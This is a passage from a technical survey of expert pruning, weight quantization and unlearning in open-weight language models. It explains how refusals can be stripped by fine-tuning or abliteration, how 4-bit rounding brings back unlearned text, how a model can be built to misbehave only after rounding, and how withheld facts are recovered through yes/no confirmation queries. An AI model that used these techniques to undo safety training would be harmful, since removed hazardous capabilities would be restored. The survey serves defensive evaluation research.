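The same dependence appears with images. *Modality-Aware Expert Pruning for MoE-Based Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) attributes a weakness at reading charts to a sample made up mostly of photographs. Adding more suitable material to the sample raised the chart score of Qwen3-VL, with half its experts deleted, by 13.9 points.

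Experts don't correspond neatly to subjects, so it is hard to delete one skill and spare the rest. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, looked for the neurons (single units within experts) that contributed most to text on each subject. Depending on the model, a tenth of the experts held between 53% and 84% of the most important 1% of neurons for a subject. The rest were scattered, and experts that served one subject usually served others too. On eleven tasks, GLM-4.7-Flash scored an average of 2.9 points higher after a quarter of the neurons were deleted than after REAP deleted a quarter of the experts.

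### Losses in languages, knowledge and refusals

Using English samples to choose which experts to delete can make a model useless in a smaller language with little harm to its English. *English Calibration Erodes Lithuanian in Expert-Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (Rasymas and Kvedaras, 2026) reports the effects of using REAP to remove a quarter of the experts from four models. Reading comprehension accuracy fell by a median of 1.7 percentage points in English and 21.4 in Lithuanian. In the worst case, Qwen3-30B still answered 93.3% of the English questions correctly, but its Lithuanian score fell from 89.9% to 22.3%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing.

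Lithuanian samples prevented most of this loss and also left English comprehension on average 2.5 points better than English samples did. The two kinds of sample kept 90 to 94% of the same experts, so a small difference in the selection had a large effect. In the last layers, Lithuanian text relies heavily on a few experts. The eight most used receive 55 to 72% of its routing choices, compared with 19 to 39% for English. English samples led REAP to delete some of the eight that Lithuanian uses most. These deletions are only correlated with the lost accuracy, since nobody put the experts back to see whether Lithuanian accuracy recovered.

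Other languages may need less protection. *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning* (Salim, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that English samples worked well for seven languages on GPT-OSS-20B when the cuts were moderate. All seven, including Chinese, Arabic and Russian, are widely used online, while Lithuanian makes up 0.17% of a recent web archive. The pruning method and the tests also differed, so the two results don't contradict each other.

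Deleting experts can reduce a model's knowledge even when the sample is general. *GEAR²* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports that deleting half the experts with REAP lowered Qwen3-30B's MMLU score from 80.1% to 61.6% and Gemma 4 26B A4B's from 74.3% to 31.0%, not far above guessing.

There is less evidence on refusals. Lasby and colleagues tested programming, math, writing, tool use and multiple-choice questions, but not whether the pruned models still refused unsafe requests. *SafeStart* (2026) cites a study by Szentmiklossy and colleagues in which compressing mixture-of-experts models made them less safe, and several others in which removing or steering a few experts linked to refusal stopped models from refusing. The researchers who removed or steered experts chose them for that link, whereas REAP would delete such experts only by accident. This is more likely if the sample contains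 no refusals, because experts that matter mainly for refusing may then get low scores. *RAZOR* (2026), which presents another pruning method, warns that safety-related answers can change even when scores on ordinary tasks hold up.

### A translator cut out of GPT-OSS

In May 2026, Martin and colleagues took specialization further by reducing GPT-OSS-20B, which has 24 layers with 32 experts each, to a translator. They had the model translate sample passages from English into German, Japanese, Bengali and Egyptian Arabic, and ranked the experts by their average router weight. They kept more experts in the layers where routing differed most between languages, generally the first and last few. This ranking worked better than REAP for translation. With half the experts deleted, the model scored 0.864 with the ranking and 0.801 with REAP, on a scale from 0 to 1.

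For the heaviest cuts, the team then trained all the remaining weights on 10,000 translations generated by the intact model. The scores below use the same scale and are averages over translations into and out of English for five languages. k is the average number of experts deleted per layer.

| k | Experts deleted | Parameters | Score before repair | Score after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 20.9 billion | 0.942 | – |
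| 16 | 50% | 11.3 billion | 0.930 | – |
| 22 | 68.75% | 7.8 billion | 0.859 | 0.904 |
| 24 | 75% | 6.6 billion | – | 0.902 |
| 28 | 87.5% | 4.2 billion | every output failed | 0.871 |

At k = 22, repair closed a little over half of the gap to the intact model, leaving a difference of 0.038. On a second, harder test, repair raised the score from 0.734 to 0.786, compared with 0.830 for the intact model.

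Much of the translation skill probably survived the deletion of experts. Before repair training, the heavily pruned models often produced malformed text, repeated themselves or never reached an answer, but the translations they did finish could still score highly. Although these may have been the easier sentences, Martin and colleagues conclude that the training mainly taught the models to complete the task reliably again. The training worked less well for Bengali and Egyptian Arabic than for the more widely used languages.

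The team tested only translation, so the specialist's other skills are unknown. A model trained for translation is the better choice for someone who needs only a translator. Google's TranslateGemma 4B, with 4.3 billion parameters, scored 0.945 on the same test, while the pruned model of about that size scored 0.871 after repair.

### Substitutes for the missing experts

Newer methods try to make the remaining parts of the model imitate the deleted experts. In an early example, *Dropping Experts, Recombining Neurons*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025) split each deleted expert into neurons, assign each neuron to the remaining expert that contains the most similar neuron, and average the grouped neurons. With half its experts removed this way, the older model Mixtral averaged 70.8% on nine tests, compared with 65.7% for the best competing method and 80.9% for the intact model.

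Another approach keeps a deleted expert's place in the router and redirects its work. *DPMA* (Irureta, Imaz and colleagues, 2026) uses training to choose whether to delete each expert, merge it or forward part of its router weight to a remaining expert. The model's original weights stay fixed during this training. With 75% of the experts removed, it scored up to 6.7 points higher than the best competing method on multiple-choice tests.

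GEAR, the method of Chen and colleagues, reuses outputs that the model has already calculated for the same token. If deleted expert i usually gave an output similar in direction to that of active expert j, then

Eᵢ(x) ≈ s × Eⱼ(x)

where s is a fixed scale for that pair. Suppose the router gives the deleted expert a weight of 0.3 and s is 1.5. The program then adds 0.45 times the active expert's output. If no active expert is similar enough, it adds the deleted expert's average output instead. An extended version, GEAR², also trains a pair of thin matrices in each layer, as in LoRA, and scales their correction by the total router weight of the missing experts.

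With half of its experts deleted, Qwen3-30B averaged 71.4% on nine tests with GEAR, 72.2% with GEAR², and 67.4% with REAP, compared with 74.5% for the intact model. The tests are multiple choice, so they don't measure how well the models write. The deleted experts took up about 27 GiB, and GEAR² stores 0.08 GiB in their place.

The substitute is too small to contain the deleted experts' knowledge. A scaled output always points in the same direction as the active expert's output, and an average is the same for every token. The thin matrices add some variation, but all the deleted experts in a layer share one pair. On Gemma 4, GEAR² raised the nine-test average from 59.2% to 64.5%, but its MMLU score was only 28.8%, lower than REAP's.

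Training corrections for the surviving experts has similar limits. In *Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts*, Jha (2026) cut Ornith-1.5-122B from 256 to 64 experts per layer, which produced a file of just under 12 GiB at about 2 bits per weight. The pruned model repeated itself until it ran out of tokens on 44 of 120 programming problems, while the intact model, rounded in the same way, never did. Some of these failures could be fixed without new weights. With a repetition penalty and a program that stopped looping answers and tried again, the pruned model solved 104 of 130 new problems. Adding small trained corrections and restoring two experts per layer raised this to 116. But these changes removed only about 23% of the error in a typical layer's output, so most of what the deleted experts had calculated was still missing. On another model, Laguna-S-2.1, the same repair raised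 the number of solved problems from 36 to 57, while the intact model solved 119.

### When the experts can come back

If the original model is public, as the ones above are, the user can download it. A user with a little spare memory could instead copy back only some of the deleted experts. Plain pruning leaves the surviving experts unchanged, so the copied experts work alongside them if the user also copies their router rows. Jha copied two experts per layer back from the public file, which added only 0.26 GiB, but then trained them further.

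If the developer publishes only the pruned version of a private model, outsiders can't recover the deleted experts. Pruning also removes the experts' router rows, so the file doesn't show which tokens they handled. Merging leaves an average that outsiders can't separate into the original experts. A file made with GEAR reveals slightly more because it keeps the full router and each deleted expert's average output, but it doesn't show how the expert responded to any particular token. Outsiders can't make such substitutes, because measuring the scales and averages requires the intact model.

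People without the intact model can still train the pruned one. Martin and colleagues also repaired their pruned translation models using existing sentence pairs instead of the intact model's output. This restored usable translation in most directions, though it was less effective than using the intact model's output. Similarly, if a model pruned using English samples had lost its Lithuanian, someone could train it on Lithuanian text. It might recover quickly because it still has most of the experts that Lithuanian uses, but Rasymas and Kvedaras did not test this.

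## Storing weights in fewer bits

Quantization keeps all of a model's layers and experts but stores each weight less precisely. Programs for running models at home often download a version with about 4 bits per weight by default, and most models lose little at that precision. At 2 to 3 bits, small models can lose the meanings of rare words while still using them fluently. Rounding can also restore what unlearning had suppressed, because it may erase the changes unlearning made to the weights.

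### How rounding works

The computer divides each weight by a fixed step, rounds the result to a whole number and stores only that number. To run the model, it multiplies the number by the step again:

stored number = round(weight ÷ step)

weight used = stored number × step

With N bits there are 2^N possible stored numbers, for example −8 to 7 at 4 bits. Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, give a common rule for choosing the step:

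step = largest weight (ignoring its sign) ÷ 2^(N−1)

Suppose the largest weight is −0.08. A weight of 0.034 then becomes:

| Bits | Step | Stored number | Weight used | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.000625 | 54 | 0.03375 | 0.00025 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 3 | 0.03 | 0.004 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.006 |

The error is at most half a step for most weights. It can reach almost a full step for the largest positive weights, because the highest stored number at 4 bits is 7, not 8. For example, a weight of 0.079 becomes 0.07. At 2 bits, the only available values are −0.08, −0.04, 0 and 0.04, so every weight between −0.02 and 0.02 becomes zero.

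A single large weight can spoil this scheme. If one weight in the matrix were −0.8, the 4-bit step would be 0.1, and the weight of 0.034 would become zero, along with every other weight smaller than 0.05 in magnitude. Most formats therefore divide a matrix into blocks of, say, 32 to 256 weights and give each block its own step, so that an outlier affects only its own block. Storing a 16-bit step for every 32 weights adds half a bit per weight, so a 4-bit format then takes up 4.5 bits per weight.

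### Common formats

Many people who run models on their own computers use GGUF, the file format of llama.cpp. Hugging Face hosts more than 200,000 GGUF files, according to *Saying, Not Knowing*. The most common GGUF formats, called K-quants, use more bits for sensitive matrices, such as those that convert tokens into numbers and back, and fewer for the rest. Q4_K_M is a medium-sized 4-bit version. Q2_K, usually the smallest available, averages about 2.6 bits per weight. It would shrink a model with 7.6 billion parameters from 15.2 GB to about 2.5 GB and raise its top speed about sixfold.

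Other 4-bit formats differ in where they place their 16 values. NF4 puts them closer together near zero, where most weights lie, while FP4 stores each weight as a 4-bit floating-point number. The methods GPTQ and AWQ choose the rounded values by running sample text through the model and trying to keep each layer's output close to the original.

All of these methods round a finished model. In quantization-aware training, which Google used for some versions of Gemma 4, the developer simulates the rounding during training. In each step, the program makes a rounded copy of the weights, runs the model with that copy, measures the error and uses it to correct the full-precision weights. Training normally corrects each weight according to how a tiny change to it would affect the error. With rounding, such a change usually has no effect because the rounded value stays the same, so the program calculates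 the correction as if the weights had not been rounded. Over many steps, the weights settle at values that still work well after rounding.

### Why the original weights cannot be computed

If a weight is stored as 3 with a step of 0.01, the original weight was between 0.025 and 0.035. In bfloat16, the 16-bit format that most current models use, more than 60 different numbers fall in that range. Two such weights have more than 3,600 possible combinations, a model has billions of weights, and nothing else in the file shows which combination is right.

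A program can convert a 4-bit file back to a 16-bit format, as lainlives did with the Gemma drafter, but every 3 becomes 0.03, whatever the original weight was. As with pruning, further training may raise the rounded model's scores but doesn't recover the original weights.

### What small models forget

*Saying, Not Knowing*, a study from October 2026, tested 27 models with 0.35 to 14 billion parameters at several precisions, using 429 rare English words such as "recondite" and "pusillanimous". The models had to write three sentences that included a given word and, in a separate test, define the word in one sentence. The table shows the share of successful answers at 16 bits and at Q2_K for some of the models.

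| Model | Word included, 16 bits | Word included, Q2_K | Correct definition, 16 bits | Correct definition, Q2_K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.0 H 1B | 91% | 89% | 84% | 48% |
| LFM2.5 1.2B | 97% | 93% | 72% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 78% | 53% | 87% | 29% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96% | 92% | 89% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95% | 91% | 90% | 87% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 99% | 98% | 89% | 87% |

At 16 bits, the Granite model correctly defined a dirge as a mournful song. At Q2_K, it wrote that "dirge" was not a recognized English word, yet it still produced a sentence about taking "a dirge through Europe". A user who saw only that the model could still write the word might not notice that it could no longer define it.

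Defining a word is harder than using it in a sentence, so any damage to the model might affect definitions more. To check this, the researchers also asked for definitions of 100 common words. The Granite model lost 44% of its correct definitions for rare words and 12% for common words, though the loss for common words could be chance. Rarity also mattered among the 429 words. Of those the model had defined correctly at 16 bits, it lost 57% of the rarest third and 37% of the least rare third.

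A likely explanation is that rare words appeared less often in the training data and the model stored their meanings less securely. Copying a word from the prompt depends more on the matrices that K-quants protect. The researchers didn't examine the weights to confirm this.

Larger models lost a much smaller share of their definitions. Most of those above 3 billion parameters lost less than 10%, even at Q2_K. The loss may depend on how many weights a model stores rather than how many it uses for each token. LFM2 8B A1B, a mixture-of-experts model, uses only about 1.5 billion of its 8.3 billion parameters at a time but lost 9% of its definitions. This is consistent with the idea that large models store knowledge more redundantly, though only two of the 27 models were mixture-of-experts models.

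At Q4_K_M, none of the 27 models with at least a billion parameters lost a significant number of definitions. Two of the three smaller models lost 8% and 13% of theirs. Mathematics follows a similar pattern. *Saying, Not Knowing* cites tests by Song and colleagues in which they reduced weights from about 5 bits to about 3. A model with 14 billion parameters still solved 89% of the GSM8K word problems, while one with 1.5 billion fell from 59% to 47%.

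As with pruning, perplexity does not distinguish between kinds of damage. At Q2_K, it rose by 45% in Qwen2.5 7B and by 48% in the Granite model, but Qwen lost 4% of its definitions and Granite lost 44%. Standard tests can also understate the loss users notice. Marchisio and colleagues, cited in the same paper, found an average loss of 1.7% on automatic tests in Japanese, but 16% when people judged answers to realistic prompts.

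### Two builds of the same model

A developer often publishes a model at 16 bits, and others then round its weights and release their own versions, called builds. The same study compared two builds of Llama 3.2 1B, one from Ollama, a program for running models locally, and one from Unsloth, a company that publishes rounded models. At Q2_K, Ollama's build lost 34.3% of its successes at including the word and 61.1% of its correct definitions, while Unsloth's lost 11.1% and 43.6%.

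The builds already gave different answers at 16 bits, before rounding. Only 63 of their 429 definitions were identical, and Unsloth's build got slightly more right (84% compared with 82%). Both builds had a perplexity of 15.14, which suggests that their weights were the same and that something else differed, such as the template that wraps the user's question.

This can't easily explain the whole gap, because the perplexity scores also diverged after rounding, to 39 for Ollama's build and 29 for Unsloth's. Builders can choose, for example, which matrices get extra bits. But neither build was better at every precision. At Q4_K_M, Unsloth's lost 5% of its definitions, while Ollama's gained 2%.

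Some builds fail completely. At Q2_K, Ollama's versions of Qwen2.5 3B, Phi-3 and Phi-3.5 could hardly define any word or use it in a sentence. Qwen's perplexity rose from 9 to almost 22,000. Users could download all three without any warning. An audit by Patodiya, cited in *Saying, Not Knowing*, found that five of 305 rounded models in Ollama's library failed every test. The cause may be errors in making the files or too much rounding for those models, and the tests can't show which.

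### How rounding can bring back forgotten text

Rounding may discard small changes that a developer made on purpose. Suppose the step is 0.01 and unlearning raises a weight by 0.002. If the weight goes from 0.031 to 0.033, the stored number remains 3. If it goes from 0.034 to 0.036, the stored number changes from 3 to 4. The stored number changes only if the weight started less than 0.002 below a rounding boundary. If the weight's position within the step is random, the chance of this is 0.002 ÷ 0.01, or 20%, so the stored number stays the same 80% of the time.

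A rounded copy of the unlearned model may therefore be almost identical to a rounded copy of the original, including what the original knew. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed this happens in practice in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*. They used MUSE, a benchmark that requires a model to forget either BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels. After applying common unlearning methods, they rounded the models to 8 and 4 bits without further training and tested them again. The forgetting held at 8 bits, but at 4 bits much of the material returned. *Forgetting That Sticks* (Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) puts the share that returned at up to 83%.

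Rounding the weights is an unusually easy way to reverse a removal. Anyone with the 16-bit file can do it on an ordinary computer without examples of the removed material, and someone who rounds the weights only to make the model fit may reverse the removal by accident. A developer can also deliberately build a model that misbehaves only after someone rounds it.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues attributed the return of the unlearned material to how little unlearning changes the weights. Unlearning methods usually take small training steps and penalize changes to the rest of the model's behavior. *QUAIL* (Mishra and Mehreen, 2026) measured the edits in a version of Llama 2 7B trained to forget the news articles. The average change was about 0.00003, and 83% of the weights had not changed. After rounding to 4 bits, more than 99.9% of the stored values were the same as in the original model. However,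 the spacing between 4-bit values was about 0.27, because they had to cover the full range of weights in a matrix or the whole model. Formats that set the spacing separately for each block of weights are much finer.

### Why small edits do not always vanish

An edit of 0.002 that leaves the stored value unchanged in 80% of cases moves it by a full step of 0.01 in the other 20%. The average change is 20% of 0.01, or 0.002, the same size as the edit. *BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization* (Yuan and Yuan, 2026) points out that small edits spread over many weights should therefore mostly survive rounding, at least in their combined effect. For the forgotten text to return, the edits must be concentrated where rounding erases them.

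Yuan and Yuan traced this concentration to the software used for unlearning, which often stores the weights in bfloat16 during training. The gaps between neighboring bfloat16 numbers grow with the size of the number. Around 0.01, they are about 0.00006 wide. A typical unlearning step changes a weight by about 0.00001, less than half a gap, so the computer rounds the weight back to its old value. The same thing happens at each later step, so the weight never changes. Around 0.003, the gaps are only about 0.000015 wide, and the same step is large enough to change the weight.

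With steps of this size, only weights below about 0.004 can change. Many 4-bit formats round all such weights to zero or very close to it, both before and after the edit. This could also explain why 83% of the weights in Mishra and Mehreen's model were unchanged. Yuan and Yuan found almost the same share of unchanged weights with the original study's software, and 88 to 95% with another widely used program. Five of the seven public unlearning codebases they examined store weights this way by default on a single graphics processor.

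To test the explanation, they repeated the news experiment with stochastic rounding during training. The computer then rounds up or down at random, with the nearer bfloat16 number more likely, instead of always choosing the nearest. A step of 0.00001 in a gap of 0.00006 moves the weight about one time in six, so small steps add up correctly. Each model's score measures how closely it continues an article when given its beginning. The original model scores about 58, and a model trained without the articles scores about 21. The 4-bit model scored 30.2 after unlearning with ordinary rounding and 0.09 after unlearning with stochastic rounding.

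This comparison exaggerates the benefit, because the models with stochastic rounding had forgotten more than they should have. Yuan and Yuan therefore also stopped the training early, when both kinds of model had forgotten about the right amount. Rounding to 4 bits raised the score by an average of 24.9 points with ordinary storage and 2.1 points with stochastic rounding, over three runs. The edits were also larger with stochastic rounding, so their size probably explains part of the difference. In a single run with ordinary storage, doubling the training step size also nearly eliminated the increase.

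How much text returns also depends on the 4-bit format. In the models with ordinary storage that stopped early, the score rose by 24.9 points with FP4, by 11.1 with GPTQ using one step per row of weights, and by 5.3 with NF4. When Yuan and Yuan gave GPTQ a separate step for each block of 64 to 256 weights, the score in one model changed by about 2 points at most. Blocks have smaller steps than whole rows, so fewer of the edited weights become zero. Better storage during training reduced the return by only 30 to 50% with simple rounding and very large blocks.

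Rounding brought back only the wording of the articles. On questions about the news, the fully trained model scored 49.4 at 16 bits and 48.4 after rounding, compared with roughly 65 before unlearning. The model had therefore kept much of its knowledge of the articles even before rounding, and rounding restored no more of it.

### Methods meant to survive rounding

Most proposed solutions make larger changes to fewer weights. Zhang, Wang and colleagues suggested training only the parts of the model that matter most for the forgotten material, with larger updates. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) concentrates the edits in selected layers and reports that more of the edits survive 4-bit rounding. It counts an edit as surviving if it is at least half the gap between adjacent 4-bit values, but an edit of exactly that size changes the stored number only about half the time.

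Abitante and colleagues trained LoRA matrices with steps at least ten times the usual size and added them to the weights before rounding. On the MUSE books, one method's 4-bit score for knowledge the model should keep rose from 50.2 to 58.1. For another method, a measure of whether an outsider can tell that the forgotten text was in the training data improved from −25.7 to −5.9, where 0 is ideal.

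Mishra and Mehreen train the model until its outputs for the forgotten examples differ from the original's by at least a set margin, half the rounding step. They report that the forgetting then survives rounding to 4 bits. Their argument for why it should survive is weaker, because many tiny edits can add up to a large change in output without changing any weight's rounded value, as happened in the models whose forgetting disappeared.

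*KUDA* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest success so far. Its method edits one matrix in each of a few neighboring layers to push the model's internal representation of the unwanted knowledge away from its original state. The table shows percentage scores on MMLU and on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help with biological or cyber attacks. Guessing gives about 25% on both tests.

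| Model | WMDP, original | WMDP, unlearned at 16 bits | WMDP, unlearned at 4 bits | MMLU, original | MMLU, unlearned at 16 bits | MMLU, unlearned at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 51.6 | 28.0 | 27.5 | 58.1 | 57.1 | 54.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.8 | 26.3 | 25.2 | 63.3 | 60.6 | 52.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 56.5 | 27.1 | 25.6 | 73.0 | 68.9 | 65.1 |

Scores on the unwanted knowledge stayed close to guessing after rounding. General knowledge scores fell by 2 to 8 points, but Fang and colleagues don't give 4-bit scores for the original models, which may have lost about as much. The method also kept the news articles forgotten at 4 bits. In the test on books, the score for knowledge the model should keep fell from 62 to 48.

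### Survivors that had barely changed

A model can pass a rounding test because unlearning removed so little that rounding had almost nothing to restore. Sadhu and colleagues ran 94 experiments with existing unlearning methods on several models. Many methods that seemed to survive rounding had lowered the score for hazardous knowledge by an average of only 1.6 percentage points even at 16 bits, which is too little to measure reliably.

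At the other extreme, a method may do so much damage that no working knowledge is left to return. The table shows Llama 3.1 8B's scores on the biology part of WMDP before and after rounding to NF4, along with its MMLU score. MANSU is the method Sadhu and colleagues propose.

| Method | Biology, 16 bits | Biology, 4 bits | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 76.3 | – | 60.3 |
| Gradient ascent, all layers | 26.0 | 31.0 | 23.5 |
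| Gradient ascent, three layers | 54.7 | 57.3 | 48.3 |
| NPO | 44.3 | 42.3 | 56.3 |
| SimNPO | 25.0 | 25.0 | 29.5 |
| MANSU | 43.0 | 39.0 | 57.3 |

Gradient ascent on all layers and SimNPO reduced the biology score to about the level of guessing, but they also reduced the general knowledge score almost to that level. SimNPO's perfect stability under rounding therefore doesn't show that it unlearned well.

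MANSU first identifies the parts of the model, about 3% of its weights, that contribute most to the unwanted answers. It trains only those parts and then enlarges any edit too small to survive rounding. Sadhu and colleagues say this guarantees that the edits survive, but they base the minimum edit size on the narrowest gap between NF4's values. The gaps are wider away from zero, where an edit of that size may still be rounded away.

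In the tests, rounding reversed none of MANSU's forgetting, and the biology score fell slightly further. But after subtracting 25 points for guessing, Llama kept about 27% of its measured biology knowledge at 4 bits, and Qwen3 8B kept about 60%. On Llama, the older method NPO did almost as well on all three measures, which weakens the claim that existing methods either lose their effect or barely change the model.

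The amount that returned was also much smaller than in the original study. The paper's text gives 6 to 7 percentage points for methods based on gradients, but its results show at most 5.7 for gradient ascent. The largest increase was 13.3 points, for SimNPO on Qwen3 8B's knowledge of cyberattacks, about half of what unlearning had removed. On the MUSE texts, which the original study also used, scores rose by no more than 1.2 points. This may be partly because Sadhu and colleagues used NF4, which also brought back much less text than FP4 in Yuan and Yuan's experiments.

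## Capabilities removed on purpose before the weights are published

Pruning and rounding damage skills by accident, and developers try to limit the damage. Some developers also remove a skill on purpose because they consider it dangerous and can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. Attempts to remove skills from finished models have mostly left those skills easy to restore. Leaving the relevant text out of the training data has worked better for narrow factual knowledge. However, when Moonshot left out text about hacking for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model still had most of the skill.

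### How this differs from cutting for size

If a smaller model is missing something, users can usually download the intact one. A developer who removes a dangerous skill withholds the intact version, and people who want the skill back can use the repair methods described in earlier sections to attack the removal. A pruned model that fails on one request in a hundred is still useful, but a removal has failed if one person in a hundred can undo it, because that person can publish the restored model.

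No change to the weights can rule out restoration completely, since anyone with enough computing power could train a new model that has the skill. Proud and Fram therefore describe the practical goal as making recovery as hard as possible without destroying related, useful skills. For example, a model that can't help with a biological attack should still be able to help a medical student.

The easiest way to restrict a model is to train the finished model to refuse certain requests. The knowledge stays in the weights, and outsiders can remove the refusals with a small amount of fine-tuning or with abliteration, which edits out the internal signal that triggers them. Unlearning aims to remove most of the knowledge itself, so that little remains for outsiders to recover. Developers can also filter the training data so that the model never learns the material. Filtering has to happen before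 or during training, whereas developers can use refusal training and unlearning after a test of the finished model reveals a problem.

### A formal test of removal

Proud and Fram, at the AI company Reflection, looked for an unlearning method that a developer could apply after such a test. In November 2026 they published results for models with 67 million to 8 billion parameters. They tried to remove harmless stand-ins for dangerous capabilities, mainly facts about geography and film directors and the ability to program in Perl. None of the methods they tried met all their requirements.

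They state the requirements as two conditions. Let θ₀ stand for the original weights and θ for the weights after the removal. The first condition limits the harm to everything the model should keep:

loss of retained skills, from θ₀ to θ ≤ ε

The second limits what an attacker can get out of the model:

maximum over a and f of M_f(cast(a(θ))) ≤ τ

Here a is any attack the attacker has the resources to carry out, f is any way of asking the question, and a(θ) is the model after the attack. "Cast" means rounding the weights to the precision at which people will run the model. M_f is the model's score on the removed capability when questions are asked in format f. The developer chooses the two limits, ε and τ. In the Perl case, Proud and Fram allowed success rates in Python and Bash to fall by less than 10 percentage points each. They also limited how much worse the model could become at predicting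 ordinary text.

The second condition is strict because only the highest score counts. Suppose τ is 20%, and a model scores 0% when asked directly, 10% after a short fine-tuning run, and 90% when it only has to confirm the right answer. Its result is 90%, so it fails. Experiments can show that a removal fails, but they cannot fully verify that it meets the condition, because nobody can try every affordable attack.

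### Facts a model withholds but still recognizes

Proud and Fram trained two versions of Qwen3 8B to refuse geography questions, such as what the capital of Canada is. If an attacker removed the refusals, the models were supposed to name a plausible but wrong place instead. Both versions refused all 159 test questions.

The researchers then had a much smaller model, with 0.6 billion parameters, suggest possible answers, such as Toronto, Vancouver and Ottawa. They asked the large model whether each suggestion was correct and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". When the true answer was among the suggestions, the large model ranked it first in 90.8% of cases without further training, compared with 96.2% for the intact model. Almost all of the knowledge was still in the model, but a test based on direct questions would have missed it.

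The method would not have helped an attacker much in this case. Over all 159 questions, including those for which the true answer was missing from the list, it was right 83.7% of the time, compared with 85.2% for taking the small model's majority answer. The questions were easy enough for a weak public model, so the large model added nothing. A weak model would suggest the right answer less often for more difficult facts, and the experiment doesn't show how well an attacker would do with those. Proud and Fram had also looked at some of the 159 facts while planning the study.

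Unlearning produced the same split between stating a fact and recognizing it. The team used representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), a common method that trains the model until unwanted text produces internal values close to a fixed random pattern, while other text produces nearly the same values as before. They tried 24 settings on two models. In the eight runs that edited a late layer, the models' accuracy at ranking possible sentence completions fell to between 47% and 60%, but when asked to confirm or reject each candidate, they still ranked the correct one first for every fact tested. All 24 settings also damaged other knowledge more than the limits allowed.

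In the experiments on film directors, the team tried a defense meant to mislead attackers about which internal signal controls refusal. Five of twelve trained models passed the initial checks, refusing at least 98.6% of the test questions before the attack and at most 3.1% afterwards. The attacked models still picked the right director from four names 94 to 99% of the time. They named the right director in only 0 to 46% of cases, compared with 57 to 61% for models without the defense, which suggests partial success. However, the two results come from different sets of questions, and the attack aimed only to stop the refusals, so one designed to recover the facts might have recovered more of them.

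Training models to withstand abliteration did not protect their refusals from fine-tuning. These models still refused 89 to 99.9% of the time after abliteration, while ordinary refusal training failed completely. After eight steps of fine-tuning, the smallest amount tested, both kinds of model had largely stopped refusing.

### A programming skill that vanished too suddenly

A program can look correct and still not work, so Proud and Fram ran the Perl programs that the models wrote and checked whether they passed a set of tests. Before unlearning, Qwen3 8B succeeded in 93.9% of its attempts at 33 problems.

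Applying RMU to all 36 layers made the skill decline gradually for several hundred training steps and then collapse. Between steps 367 and 373, the share of solved attempts fell from 45.5% to 11.4%, so retention dropped from 0.48 to 0.12. RepNoise, a method that pushes the model's internal values toward random noise, caused a sharp drop within a single step. Later versions of the RepNoise models also lost 20 to 25 percentage points in Bash, more than twice the limit.

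A developer who wants to stop just before such damage cannot rely on the probability that the model gives to correct Perl code as a warning sign, although it is much quicker to measure than running programs. At the same drop in probability, retention of working Perl was 0.07 to 0.24 for models unlearned with RepNoise and 0.85 to 0.92 for models unlearned with NPO, a gentler method.

Editing fewer layers made the decline easier to control. The team counted a removal as clean if retention in Perl fell to 0.44 or lower while Python, Bash and general text stayed within their limits. RMU on a single layer achieved this in five of five runs, whereas versions that edited several layers did so in at most two. After the narrow edits, the model's failed programs were still recognizable as Perl. In a pilot run, broad edits led to truncated or empty answers, which suggests they had damaged the model's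 ability to produce output and not just its knowledge of Perl.

After training on eight examples, all five clean models regained at least half of what they had lost. A model at the 0.44 limit would therefore reach a retention of at least 0.72. Eight examples, like the four pictures that restored Chameleon's image output, are too few to have taught the skill, so most of it must have remained in the weights. However, Proud and Fram had no control model that had never learned Perl.

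The clean results also depended partly on hindsight, because the researchers saved the model many times during training and chose the best version afterwards. When they tried to stop five new all-layer runs at the right moment, three damaged Bash before removing enough Perl. They then added Bash to the examples of skills to keep, but all five further runs still damaged Bash first. The two sets of runs weren't designed for a direct comparison, so they don't show that the added examples made the problem worse. The experiments don't prove that the number of layers was decisive either, because changing it also changed which layers the researchers edited and how strongly.

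### Changes too small for 16-bit storage

Rounding weights to 4 bits can bring back text a model was trained to forget, and storing weights at 16 bits during training can block small steps. If a program trains with 32-bit numbers, the small steps add up, and it rounds the total only once, when it saves the file at 16 bits. That rounding still discards any change smaller than about 0.2 to 0.4% of the weight's size.

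Proud and Fram found that a removal can look stronger during training than it is in the published file. In their first Perl experiments with two unlearning methods, the probability of correct code fell 2.3 to 7.2 times as far in the 32-bit model as in the saved copy. A developer who tested only the 32-bit model would overestimate the removal. A follow-up experiment that measured this effect more carefully was inconclusive.

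Rounding can also erase some of a restored skill. The team retrained a model from which they had removed Perl, using 20 combinations of training strength and number of examples, and tested each result at both precisions. In the weakest attack, which used eight examples, 82% of the recovered skill disappeared at 16 bits. The margin of error is wide (51% to 107%), and values above 100% mean that the rounded model did worse than before the attack. With stronger training, almost all of the recovered skill remained. Saving at 16 bits is therefore no defense, but a researcher who tests only a weak attack at that precision might wrongly conclude that the removal holds.

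The number of changes lost in rounding doesn't reliably predict behavior. In eight smaller models that the researchers had fine-tuned to stop refusing, rounding erased 37 to 41% of the weight changes. Out of 200 harmful requests, the number each model complied with changed by between −8 and +4. The researchers note that their comparisons changed the precision of both the weights and the calculations, so they don't isolate the effect of storage precision.

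### Searching for the right weights first

Some methods for removing a fact from a model first try to locate the weights that hold it, so that developers can delete those and leave the rest alone. Proud and Fram tested four such methods, and none was clearly better than editing without a search.

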